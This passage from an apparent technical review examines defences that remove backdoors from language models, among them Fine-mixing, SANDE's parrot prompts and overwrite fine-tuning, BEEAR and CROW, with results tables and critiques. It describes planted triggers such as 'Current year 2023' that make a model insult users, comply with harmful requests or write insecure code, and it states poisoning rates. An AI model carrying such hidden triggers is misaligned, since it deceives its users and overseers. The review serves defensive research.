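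$$w^{\text{mix}}=w^{\text{pre}}\odot(1-m)+w^{B}\odot m.$$

Here $w^{\text{pre}}$ are the original weights, $w^{B}$ are the backdoored ones, and $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones. Some of the weights return to their original values, which disrupts both the backdoor and part of what the classifier learned about its task. The user then fine-tunes the mixed weights on a small clean dataset to restore performance on the task.

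A second step looks for trigger words by checking word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. If the attacker used a rare word as the trigger, poisoned training will have moved its embedding much further than the word's normal frequency would explain. The defender divides the size of each embedding's change by the logarithm of the word's frequency and resets the 200 embeddings with the highest values. In one example, the trigger word had a value of 0.44, while all other words were below 0.1.

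Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, using 64 clean examples for fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell from 100% to averages of 17%, 18% and 12%, while ordinary fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning left it at almost 100%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since a model with 90% accuracy misclassifies about one review in ten even without a trigger, but that doesn't explain the worst case, in which the rate was still 66%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning the original BERT on the same 64 examples, instead of repairing the suspect model, would have been safer but gave an accuracy of only 69% to 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for Fine-mixing.

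Other researchers adapted trigger inversion to text. Neural Cleanse improves its pattern by changing pixel values slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is to give each position in the trigger a weight for every word in the vocabulary, and to feed the model the weighted average of the words' embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them.

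The search may then settle on a mixture that activates the backdoor even though no single word in it does. To prevent this, the defender has to push one word's weight towards 1 and the others towards 0. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating and normalising these scores gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the defender first multiplies the scores by 5, the first word gets a weight of 0.99. If the defender does this too early, the search gets stuck on whichever word has the highest score at that point.

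Three early methods were designed to detect backdoors in text classifiers. T-Miner (Azizi and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate model to generate text that contains the trigger, as Li and colleagues summarise it in the SANDE paper. DBS (Shen and colleagues, 2022) optimises word weights and pushes them towards a single word. PICCOLO, also from 2022, searches over weighted words too. A trigger recovered by any of these methods could then be used for training, as in Neural Cleanse.

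### What changes when the output is text

A language model has no short list of labels to try. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on a small face-recognition model. At that rate, testing each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama2's vocabulary as the first token of a target response would take more than five days, and testing every three-token phrase would take about 15 million years. The outlier test would also be hard to apply, because phrases are not roughly comparable in the way labels are. Almost any input makes a polite phrase easier to elicit than an insult, so a phrase that needs only a small trigger may be common rather than the target of a backdoor.

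The attacker's target may also be a behaviour rather than a phrase. Li and colleagues mention backdoors that give normal text a chosen sentiment, and others that make the model comply with harmful requests. Many different outputs can show the same behaviour, so the term ℓ in the Neural Cleanse objective has no fixed target $y_t$. I-BAU needs no target because it looks for a perturbation that makes the model as wrong as possible. This works less well when many different answers are correct, because a perturbation can raise the loss on the reference answer just by making the model word a correct answer differently.

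A triggered answer can also be mostly correct. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but the SANDE model may follow its insult with a good answer. Write *r* for the target response, *y* for the correct answer that follows it, and *x* for the triggered prompt. The probability of the whole answer splits into two parts:

$$\log p(r,y\mid x)=\log p(r\mid x)+\log p(y\mid x,r).$$

Training the model to make the whole answer less likely lowers both terms, but the second is part of the model's ordinary ability, so the repair has to separate them. Li and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the target response always comes first. A target in the middle of the answer, such as a security hole in a long program, would be harder to isolate.

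Scoring is harder for the same reasons. With a classifier, the tester counts how often triggered inputs receive the target label. Li and colleagues count an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains the target response, which works for "You are stupid" but would miss a differently worded insult. For a behaviour without fixed wording, a person or another model has to judge each answer, and some of those judgements will be wrong. The tester also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger, because clean models write insecure code too. The ASR also depends on how many answers the tester draws for each prompt, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

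The defender's clean data also covers less of what the model can do. A hundred clean images can include every class of a ten-class problem several times, but no small dataset covers all of a language model's abilities, so some are neither repaired nor checked for lost utility. Clean reference models are rarer too. Zhang and colleagues considered the original BERT clean because it came from a trusted publisher, but its pretraining data could still have been poisoned.

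### Which ideas carried over

SANDE adapts the two steps of Neural Cleanse to generated text. The defender first trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed among the input embeddings, in place of the mask and pattern. This step uses a target response that someone has seen the model produce, rather than trying every label. The defender then trains the model to give the correct answer despite the soft prompt, just as Neural Cleanse trains a classifier to give the correct label despite the pattern.

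This makes one part of the task easier than it was for text classifiers. T-Miner and DBS look for actual words because a readable trigger is evidence of an attack. A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor can leave the vectors as they are and doesn't have to turn mixtures into words.

Neural Cleanse penalises large patterns because a small one is more likely to use the shortcut the attacker planted. SANDE limits the number of vectors in its soft prompt but has no such penalty, so a flexible enough prompt might make even a clean model produce the insult. Training against that prompt would not necessarily affect the backdoor, just as finding a trigger that looks like an airplane in an image classifier reveals nothing about the attacker's patch.

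If nobody has seen the target response, the defender needs a substitute for the list of labels. BAIT, a later method for scanning language models, searches for the response. I-BAU's minimax approach needs a continuous space to search for perturbations, which a language model's embeddings and activations provide. Distillation and Fine-mixing require less adaptation because both work on weights or activations regardless of what the output means. In Li and colleagues' tests on language models, however, the distillation method NAD left ASRs above 80%, while Fine-mixing reduced them to 0% with the help of a clean reference model.

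## How does Simulate and Eliminate work, and what did its tests show?

Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE) removes a backdoor by training the model to answer normally when its input contains the trigger or a substitute for it. If the defender knows the trigger, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) is enough. If the defender knows only the target response, or only its first token, SANDE first builds a substitute for the trigger, called the parrot prompt, and then applies OSFT to it. Li, Chen and colleagues described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Backdoor Removal for Generative Large Language Models*. The final version by Li and colleagues, *Simulate and Eliminate*, appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

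### Overwriting a known trigger

Let *t* be the trigger, *r* the target response, and *x* and *y* a clean prompt and its correct answer. A defender who knows *t* and *r* can recreate the attacker's data by inserting *t* into *x* and placing *r* before *y*. Gradient-ascent unlearning then reverses the attacker's training. It changes the weights θ to minimise

$$L_{UL}(\theta)=\sum\log p_\theta(r,y\mid t,x),$$

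where the sum runs over the recreated examples. The smaller this sum is, the less likely the model is to produce the poisoned answers.

Li and colleagues object that this also makes the correct answer after the insult less likely. It may even affect the answer more than the insult, because the push on a token's score is again proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. In the backdoored Llama2, the trigger raised the probability of the insult to nearly 100%. If each insult token has a probability of 0.999 and the answer tokens average 0.6, the push is 0.001 on each insult token and 0.4 on the average answer token, so the early training steps mostly make the answer less likely.

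Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the gradient grows as *p* falls and log *p* has no lower limit. The defender has to stop before the model breaks down. Applying gradient ascent only to the insult would avoid penalizing the answer, but it would not specify what the model should write instead of the insult.

OSFT specifies the replacement. It minimises

$$L_{OSFT}(\theta)=-\sum\log p_\theta(y\mid t,x),$$

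which trains the model to give the correct answer straight away even though the trigger is present. Suppose the correct answer begins with "The". With the trigger present, "The" has a probability of at most 0.001 as the first token, so the push on it is close to its maximum. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so raising "The" lowers the "You" that opens the insult. The model can usually predict the rest of the answer once it has begun, so training changes less there. The push also fades as the model learns the answer. The formula doesn't contain *r*, so a defender who knows the trigger doesn't need to know the target response.

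Li and colleagues write in their fine-tuning survey that OSFT damages utility much less than gradient ascent does. The argument above makes this plausible, but the SANDE experiments don't confirm it because they include no gradient-ascent run.

### Imitating an unknown trigger

A defender who knows *r* but not *t* starts with the simulation stage. The parrot prompt *q* is a soft prompt placed before the clean prompt, and its vectors start at zero. The defender freezes the model's weights and adjusts only *q* to minimise

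$$L_{PP}(q)=-\sum\log p_\theta(r\mid q,x).$$

This makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the target response, whatever the prompt. The loss covers only *r*, so the parrot doesn't have to control what follows.

In the elimination stage, the defender freezes the parrot and trains the weights with OSFT, using *q* in place of *t*:

$$L_{elim}(\theta)=-\sum\log p_\theta(y\mid q,x).$$

One pair in Alpaca consists of a question about the data type of "Mountain climbers climb Mount Everest" and the answer that it is a string. The table shows what happens to this pair from the attack to the final test.

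| Step | Input | Text that training makes more likely | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | "Current year 2023" and the question | "You are stupid", then the answer | Weights |
| OSFT | "Current year 2023" and the question | The answer | Weights |
| SANDE, simulation | Parrot and the question | "You are stupid" | Parrot |
| SANDE, elimination | Parrot and the question | The answer | Weights |
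| Test | "Current year 2023" and the question | None; the tester looks for the insult | Nothing |

SANDE never trains on the real trigger, so if the insult no longer appears in the test, the effect of overwriting the parrot must have carried over to the real trigger.

SANDE-P is a variant for defenders who know only part of the target response. In the experiments, that part was the first token, so the parrot learned to make answers begin with "You". Li and colleagues present this as the case in which both the trigger and the target response are unknown. They assume that a defender can discover part of the response, but they supplied the token themselves and did not run a detector. The experiments therefore don't show what happens if the defender picks the wrong token or has never seen the backdoor activate.

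### Attack success after the repair

Li and colleagues planted the "Current year 2023" backdoor in both models using either Alpaca or 200,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of questions with answers from GPT models. They kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. Their 5% poisoning rate made the attack strong, since a rate of 0.5% was enough to bring the ASR close to 100%.

Each repair except DPO used 10,000 examples. In the in-domain series, these came from the dataset the model had been fine-tuned on, and in the out-of-domain series they came from the other dataset. DPO used its own preference data, so it has one result per model. Each cell in the table gives the in-domain ASR first and the out-of-domain ASR second, in percent.

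| Method | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.98 | 99.97 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 99.92 / 5.66 | 94.88 / 1.15 | 99.88 / 98.59 | 96.47 / 99.05 |
| DPO | 99.80 | 99.95 | 100 | 99.95 |
| NAD | 92.96 / 0.02 | 82.63 / 0.01 | 93.81 / 97.02 | 89.41 / 0.01 |
| Fine-mixing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SANDE-P | 0.13 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0 / 0 |
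| SANDE | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0 | 0.34 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0 |
| OSFT | 0.02 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The most informative comparison is between clean fine-tuning and OSFT, which train on the same kind of prompts and answers and differ mainly in that OSFT's prompts contain the trigger. On in-domain data, the attack success rate stays at 94.88% or more after clean fine-tuning and falls to 0.02% or less after OSFT. This agrees with the earlier finding that clean training works when it covers the planted behaviour.

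SANDE is almost as effective as OSFT and doesn't require knowing the trigger. The highest attack success rate in the table for models treated with SANDE is 0.34%. Fine-mixing does slightly better, but it uses a clean reference model.

Clean fine-tuning on out-of-domain data nearly removed the backdoor from both Llama2 models but left it at about 99% in both Qwen models. Li and colleagues point out that the Llama2 result contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors survived safety training, but they do not explain why the Llama2 and Qwen models differed.

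Part of the explanation may be that the in-domain examples were familiar and so produced only small gradients, as may have happened with Zhan and colleagues' coding agent before they switched to new records. Qwen may also have had less to learn from the out-of-domain data. Fine-tuning on that data changed Qwen's utility benchmark scores by less than a point, but raised one of the scores of the Llama2 model trained on Alpaca by 16 points. However, the other Llama2 model's scores changed by only one or two points and its backdoor still disappeared, so this can't be the whole explanation.

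The result also makes some of SANDE's successes less impressive, because clean fine-tuning alone removes most of the backdoor's effect on the two Llama2 models with out-of-domain data. The six other settings are better tests of SANDE, since clean fine-tuning leaves the attack success rate at 94.88% or higher.

### The cost in utility and computation

The next table averages the changes Li and colleagues measured on MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, in percentage points relative to the backdoored model. Each cell again gives the in-domain result first.

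| Method | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | +1.8 / +13.1 | +1.3 / −1.6 | +0.2 / +0.4 | +0.3 / +0.5 |
| Fine-mixing | −4.2 / +5.2 | −3.6 / −9.4 | −0.8 / −1.2 | −1.9 / −1.8 |
| SANDE-P | −2.2 / +4.2 | −5.5 / −8.3 | −2.6 / −3.4 | −4.4 / −3.7 |
| SANDE | −0.8 / +5.8 | −3.8 / −6.6 | −2.0 / −2.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
| OSFT | +0.4 / +3.8 | −1.1 / −6.4 | +0.7 / −1.1 | +0.5 / −0.1 |

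The paper's abstract describes the harm to utility as minimal, which is fair for OSFT on in-domain data. SANDE usually lowers utility by a few points, about the same as Fine-mixing. It does better than Fine-mixing in four of the eight settings and worse in the other four, and several of the gaps are under a point. The paper reports no margins of error, so small gaps may mean nothing. SANDE's clear advantage is that it works without a clean reference model.

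SANDE-P reduces the model's ordinary performance more than SANDE does in seven of the eight settings. Li and colleagues suggest that learned parrots are less effective than the original trigger and inevitably cause some loss. The parrot may also elicit the response by using some of the model's ordinary abilities, in which case training against it would damage them.

SANDE and OSFT improved the Llama2 model trained on Alpaca, but less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenOrca improved the model by 13.1 points, probably because the new data was better practice for exam questions. With data from the same source, SANDE improved it by only 5.8 points and OSFT by only 3.8. A defender who compares the repaired model only with the backdoored one would see an improvement and miss the larger gain that the same data could have given.

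These benchmarks also miss some kinds of damage. OSFT teaches the model to answer as though the trigger were absent. This is harmless for "Current year 2023" in most prompts, but Li and colleagues also tested the trigger "Who are you", which is a question people ask. Neither MMLU nor ARC would show whether the repaired model had learned to ignore that question.

The repairs take little computing time. On Nvidia H800 cards, a type of data-centre processor, SANDE took about 40 minutes on one card for Llama2 and 20 minutes for Qwen1.5. OSFT took half as long but used two cards, so total card time was about the same. Planting the backdoor in Llama2 had taken two cards one hour on Alpaca and five hours on OpenOrca.

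### Other responses, triggers and positions

Three further tests varied the attack or the parrot. In one, the trigger stayed the same but the Qwen model responded with one of several insults at random. All three versions of the method reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%, while clean fine-tuning left it at 100%. The largest loss on any benchmark was 3.3 points. The test would be stronger evidence of generalisation if the parrot had been trained on only one of the insults and the others had disappeared too, but it is unclear from the description which insults the defender knew.

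In another test, Li and colleagues planted four pairs of trigger and insult in Qwen models trained on Alpaca, then repaired the models with OpenOrca. OSFT reduced the ASR to 0% for every pair. SANDE and SANDE-P also reduced it to 0% for three pairs, but for the fourth it remained at 1.31% with SANDE and 1.35% with SANDE-P. The test is a useful check because clean fine-tuning had failed in the corresponding setting with the original trigger. Utility fell more than in the main experiment, and SANDE lowered scores on the ARC challenge set by 4.9 to 6.8 points.

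The last test moved the parrot to different positions in the prompt. The ASR after SANDE-P never exceeded 0.04%, and the researchers conclude that position does not matter. However, they ran this test on the Llama2 model trained on Alpaca and repaired it with OpenOrca. Clean fine-tuning without any parrot leaves an ASR of only 5.66% in that setup, so the failure of a badly placed parrot would have been hard to detect. Repeating the test on Qwen would be more informative.

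All these tests used one trigger at a time. An attacker could plant several, and a single parrot might imitate only one of them. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues lists this as a limit of SANDE, and SANDE's developers suggest future work on a parrot that imitates several triggers at once.

### Why would overwriting the parrot affect the real trigger?

The parrot and the trigger both make the model produce the insult, but they need not do so in the same way. Whether the repair carries over depends on how much the two have in common inside the model. The gradient formula from the earlier discussion of clean fine-tuning makes this more precise. Let $L_t$ be the OSFT loss with the real trigger in the prompt, and let $G_t$ and $G_q$ be the gradients of the OSFT loss with the trigger and with the parrot. After one small elimination step with learning rate η,

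$$L_t(\theta-\eta G_q)\;\approx\;L_t(\theta)-\eta\,G_t^{\top}G_q.$$

The step weakens the real backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the defender overwrites the model's response to the parrot prompt but leaves the real backdoor intact.

Li and colleagues expect the parrot to influence the model much as the trigger does. That could happen because the backdoor already gives the model a way to produce the insult. If a small change in the parrot's vectors is enough to activate the backdoor, gradient descent may find that change before any other that produces the insult. Elimination would then change the weights that the real trigger relies on.

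But a soft prompt might also produce the insult without any shortcut, and other experiments support this worry. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, recovered arbitrary sentences almost perfectly by optimising the vectors they fed into a model, without changing the model's parameters. *Memory Tokens* (2025) shows that a single trained embedding can also make an unchanged model reproduce an exact text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that this works even for random text, which a model can't complete from its knowledge of language.

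A three-word insult is a much shorter target, though it is difficult in a different way because the same parrot vectors have to work with thousands of prompts. Still, a written instruction to begin every answer with "You are stupid" would probably work on many clean models, and a parrot could have the same effect. A parrot that produces the insult is therefore not evidence that the model has a backdoor or that the parrot has found it.

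The researchers do not report running two control experiments. In the first, they would fine-tune Llama2 on the same data without poison and then train a parrot on that model. If the parrot needed just as many steps to produce the insult as it did on the backdoored model, the backdoor could not have helped much. In the second, they would skip the simulation stage and apply OSFT to an untrained soft prompt, which would show whether the parrot has to imitate anything at all.

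Without these controls, there are at least two other possible explanations for SANDE's success. One is that elimination makes the insult less likely at the start of an answer, whatever in the prompt has raised its probability. This would do little harm to the model, because polite answers never begin that way. Clean fine-tuning wouldn't have this effect, because the insult already has a negligible probability on clean prompts.

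This explanation fits SANDE-P particularly well. Many ordinary answers begin with "You", so a parrot can make the model start with this word without activating the backdoor. Yet SANDE-P works about as well as SANDE. If training has made "You" an unlikely first token after unusual input, the model will rarely begin the insult, even if it still recognises the trigger.

The other explanation is that the model learns to ignore unfamiliar material added to a prompt. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this as a complete explanation. The researchers planted several backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three unusual words, and removed them one at a time. Their removal data contained the trigger but continued with normal text, so the method was essentially OSFT applied to web pages. Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed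 others too. But two backdoors with fixed phrases as their target responses still worked close to 100% of the time on average when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, so learning to ignore one set of unusual words was not enough to disable them.

Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one backdoor tended to suppress another only when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the second one directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) suggests that different backdoors may share internal mechanisms. Both results make transfer from the parrot to the trigger plausible, but neither study trained a parrot. Someone could test this directly in SANDE by repairing one copy of a model with the real trigger and another with the parrot, then comparing how each repair changed the activations on triggered prompts.

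Which explanation is right matters for backdoors that produce something other than a fixed phrase. If SANDE overwrites the link the trigger uses, it might also work against a backdoor that switches the language or makes the model comply with harmful requests, provided the defender can give the parrot suitable examples. If it mainly makes one opening phrase less likely, it would do little against a behaviour that can begin in many ways. Every target Li and colleagues tested was a fixed insult at the start of the answer, so their results fit both explanations.

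### Backdoors from pretraining

Li and colleagues cite the danger of poisoned web data as a reason for SANDE. In their abstract, they describe the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* as coming from pretraining, although Hubinger and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also planted their test backdoors by fine-tuning, and they did no other training between the attack and the repair.

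In the tested situation, an owner with clean data would need to redo only the fine-tuning of Llama2, which would take about ten card-hours even on OpenOrca. SANDE took less than one card-hour and needed only 10,000 clean examples, so it still has an advantage over retraining. But it saves a lot of compute only when the poison entered during pretraining, and the experiments don't cover that case.

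Bouger and colleagues have provided independent evidence that overwriting a known trigger works on such a backdoor. They used Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers deliberately included language-switching backdoors in the pretraining data. One trigger makes the model continue in French and another in German. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore either trigger removed both backdoors. The removal runs took only 20 training steps, though each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens each.

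That result supports OSFT, where the defender knows the trigger, but not the harder step of finding a usable parrot. A backdoor from pretraining may also be harder to notice, because its target response could be among billions of documents that nobody at the company has read. SANDE can't start without at least the beginning of that response.

### Later comparisons with SANDE

Two papers that propose new removal methods leave SANDE out of their comparisons. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) compares its method with NAD and several others on a sentiment task, and *Patcher* (2026) compares its method with ten others on Llama.

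In a later test, SANDE had almost no effect, unlike in the original experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, applied it to two backdoors in Llama 2 models that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca with 1% poisoned data. One backdoor required two trigger words in the same prompt, and SANDE lowered its ASR only from 89.95% to 89.45%. The other responded to an emotional style of writing, and its ASR fell only from 99.55% to 99.45%. On 2,000 test prompts, these changes amount to ten and two fewer successful attacks.

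In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than the repair did, so the repair can't have overwritten much. After four passes over the clean data, the ASR was 74.25% for the two-word backdoor and 94.10% for the emotional one.

The form of the trigger might partly explain this. An emotional style affects the whole prompt, so the model may process it differently from a few vectors at the front. But the two-word trigger is much closer to those in the original experiments, and SANDE failed to remove that backdoor too. The repair may also have been too weak. Liu and colleagues measured changes in clean accuracy of at most 0.3 points after SANDE, whereas the original repairs often moved benchmark scores by several points. The two studies used different measures, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Much of the effect depends on how long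 the elimination stage ran and how much of the target response the parrot had learned. Including the original "Current year 2023" backdoor in the same test would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The new triggers would be the likely cause if SANDE had removed only that backdoor, and the setup would be the likely cause if it had failed on all three.

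## Can a backdoor be elicited when neither trigger nor response is known?

SANDE needs at least the first token of the target response. An owner who has never seen the backdoor activate knows neither this token nor the trigger, so researchers have tried two other approaches. Some search the model's activations for a disturbance that acts like a trigger, then train the model to withstand it. Others try to recover the backdoor's text by finding the target response, extracting the poisoned data, or training the model to output its own trigger. All of these methods rely on assumptions in place of the missing knowledge, usually about what the attacker wanted or what a backdoor does inside a model. They can work well when their assumptions hold, but some have failed badly in other researchers' tests.

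### BEEAR: one perturbation in place of the trigger

I-BAU looked for a single worst-case perturbation of an image and trained a classifier to withstand it. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a language model's activations. They recorded activations at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models, for prompts with and without the trigger, and projected them onto the directions in which they varied most. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. If this holds in general, adding one vector to the activations can stand in for an unknown trigger.

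The defender needs a list of harmful requests $x_i$. Each comes with a safe answer $y_i^{s}$, such as a refusal, and an unwanted answer $y_i^{h}$, which in most of the experiments was just the token "Sure". Write $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output when δ is added to the activations at the chosen layer. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big].$$

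The loss ℓ is small when the model finds an answer likely, so δ* makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely across all the requests at once. The outer step then keeps δ* fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{s}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(p_j),q_j\big).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The second trains it on ordinary prompts $p_j$ and answers $q_j$ to preserve utility. The defender repeats both steps, starting δ from zero each time. BEEAR leaves out I-BAU's extra gradient term, so it uses the plain alternation that I-BAU was designed to improve on.

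In practice, δ covers only the last five tokens of the prompt, but it doesn't have to match the trigger's position. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a version that searches for actual tokens to put at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, searching for 12 tokens reduced the ASR from 83.33% to 3.33%. When the same trigger was at the start, the search left the ASR at 71.67%. BEEAR left it at 4.17% and 7.50% in the same two cases, and took about six minutes, while the token search took more than 20 hours.

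### How well BEEAR worked in its own tests

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged whether it complied. In the eighth, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and a program checked the code.

| Backdoored models | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Four with a short phrase as the trigger | 76% to 83% | 4% to 8% |
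| One with a long passage as the trigger | 82% | 0% |
| Two with poisoned preference training | 95% and 92% | 0.8% each |
| One that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The result for insecure code is the least certain. A model that still wrote insecure code 10% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of passing all 17 tasks. The defender also had unusually good information, because the 1,000 examples of unwanted code came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset. For the other models, "Sure" was only a rough guess at what the attacker had trained them to write.

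All eight models scored higher on MT-Bench after the repair, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. MT-Bench measures utility with open-ended questions, and a stronger model grades the answers on a ten-point scale. But the backdoored models had low scores to begin with. One scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 afterwards, while the original Llama 2 chat model can reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop the repair, so it isn't an independent check.

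BEEAR therefore doesn't require the wording of the target response, but the defender must still know what kind of behaviour to look for. Zeng and colleagues note that it may be less effective if the defender trains against general harmful compliance but the attacker wanted the model to output a particular web address. Like SANDE's parrot prompt, the perturbation may have little to do with the backdoor. Earlier research had found directions in the activations of ordinary models that control whether they refuse, so an inner step that searches for compliance might find one of those instead. Training against that direction could make the model refuse more reliably without changing how it responds to the trigger.

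Like BEEAR, targeted latent adversarial training perturbs activations to bring out an unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to behave well anyway, but it finds a separate perturbation for each example instead of one for all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports in its review of defences that this training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The claim covers only the models tested and does not extend to complete removal. The defender still has to specify the unwanted behaviour.

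### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

Instead of defining unwanted behaviour, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) assume in *CROW* that activations change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, and that a trigger makes them change abruptly. They saw this pattern in Llama-2-7B with two backdoors, one that made its answers negative and one that made it refuse requests.

CROW measures the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the activation for token *t* at layer *l*, the consistency loss for a prompt of *T* tokens in a model with *N* layers is

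$$L_{cons}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

For each clean prompt, CROW first changes every number in the input embeddings by a small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases this loss. It then runs the altered embeddings through the model and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{LM}+\alpha\,L_{cons}^{adv},$$

where $L_{LM}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean example and $L_{cons}^{adv}$ is the consistency loss with the altered embeddings. The number α sets how much consistency counts.

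Min and colleagues argue that this stops a trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the model. A small disturbance that grows by 10% at each of 32 layers ends up 21 times as large, while one that grows by only 1% per layer ends up less than 40% larger. The argument has a gap because a layer can leave the activations of clean prompts nearly unchanged and still react strongly to a small change in one particular direction. The altered embeddings are meant to expose such reactions, but the direction that most increases inconsistency on clean prompts need not be the one the trigger uses.

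In the original tests, CROW needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Min and colleagues tested it on five models and several kinds of backdoor, in 32 combinations. They write that CROW consistently reduced the ASR below 5%, but their results show this for 28 of the 32. The highest remaining ASR was 25%, for a backdoor with several trigger components that made Llama-2-13B refuse requests.

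Another exception shows how hard the method is to tune. CROW left one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B with an ASR of 19.63%, and raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. The researchers could tell that α needed raising because they knew the trigger and could measure the ASR. A real defender could measure only the effect on utility, and in another test a higher α lowered the MT-Bench score.

CROW also reduces utility more than a comparison with the backdoored model shows. Llama-2-7B models with backdoors that made their answers negative averaged 2.51 on MT-Bench before the repair and 3.77 after CROW. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised the average to 5.27 but left an average ASR of 10.17%, compared with 0.52% for CROW.

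### Why both methods did worse in a later comparison

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana and colleagues compared BEEAR and CROW with their own method. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. The trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the MT-Bench score.

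| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% / 5.30 | 57.58% / 5.40 | 75.76% / 5.16 | 8.08% / 1.59 |
| Style | 92.93% / 5.21 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 58.59% / 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% / 5.04 | 24.24% / 5.32 | 76.77% / 4.89 | 16.16% / 4.56 |

CROW had almost no effect. The test used 99 prompts, so the three reductions amount to eight, two and one fewer successful attacks. The most likely reason is the low learning rate. Iwahana and colleagues used 0.0001, a tenth of the rate in the original CROW paper, with the same number of passes over the data. Their α of 10 was towards the high end of the range that Min and colleagues tried, but a higher α mainly changes the balance between the two losses and may not make up for smaller steps. The small changes in MT-Bench score also suggest that the repair changed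 the model very little.

The type of backdoor may have contributed to the failure. Min and colleagues had not tested CROW on backdoors that disable refusals, and their clean data consisted of general instructions, which do little to teach a model to refuse. When they tried CROW against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a clean model to comply with harmful requests, it lowered the success rate only from 63% to 29%, even with α at 11. Fine-tuning on refusals, which directly targets the planted behaviour, did better than CROW for all three triggers in the table. Repeating the random-string test with CROW's original learning rate would show how much of the failure is due to the settings.

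BEEAR's ASR for the random string was only 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score of 1.59 means that the model had become nearly useless. Iwahana and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would have raised the ASR. Since the ASR was low, the damaged model probably refused almost everything, including ordinary requests.

In the original method, the defender watches MT-Bench and stops when the score stabilises. Doing so would have revealed the collapse, and stopping earlier might have preserved more utility, though probably at a higher ASR. Iwahana and colleagues used BEEAR's published code with mostly default settings and reported one run per case. Their results fairly represent what a defender might get without tuning, but don't show the best either method can do. The original results have the opposite bias, because the developers chose settings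 that suited their own test models.

The style backdoor result is harder to explain by settings alone. BEEAR kept a reasonable MT-Bench score in that test but left an ASR of 58.59%. Its original tests used only fixed pieces of text as triggers, while a style changes the whole prompt. The inner step may have found a perturbation too different from the style's effect. Li and colleagues also found in their fine-tuning survey that how well a defence works depends on both the model's architecture and its existing safety training, and the newer Llama model differs from the older ones in both.

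### From a perturbation to a readable trigger

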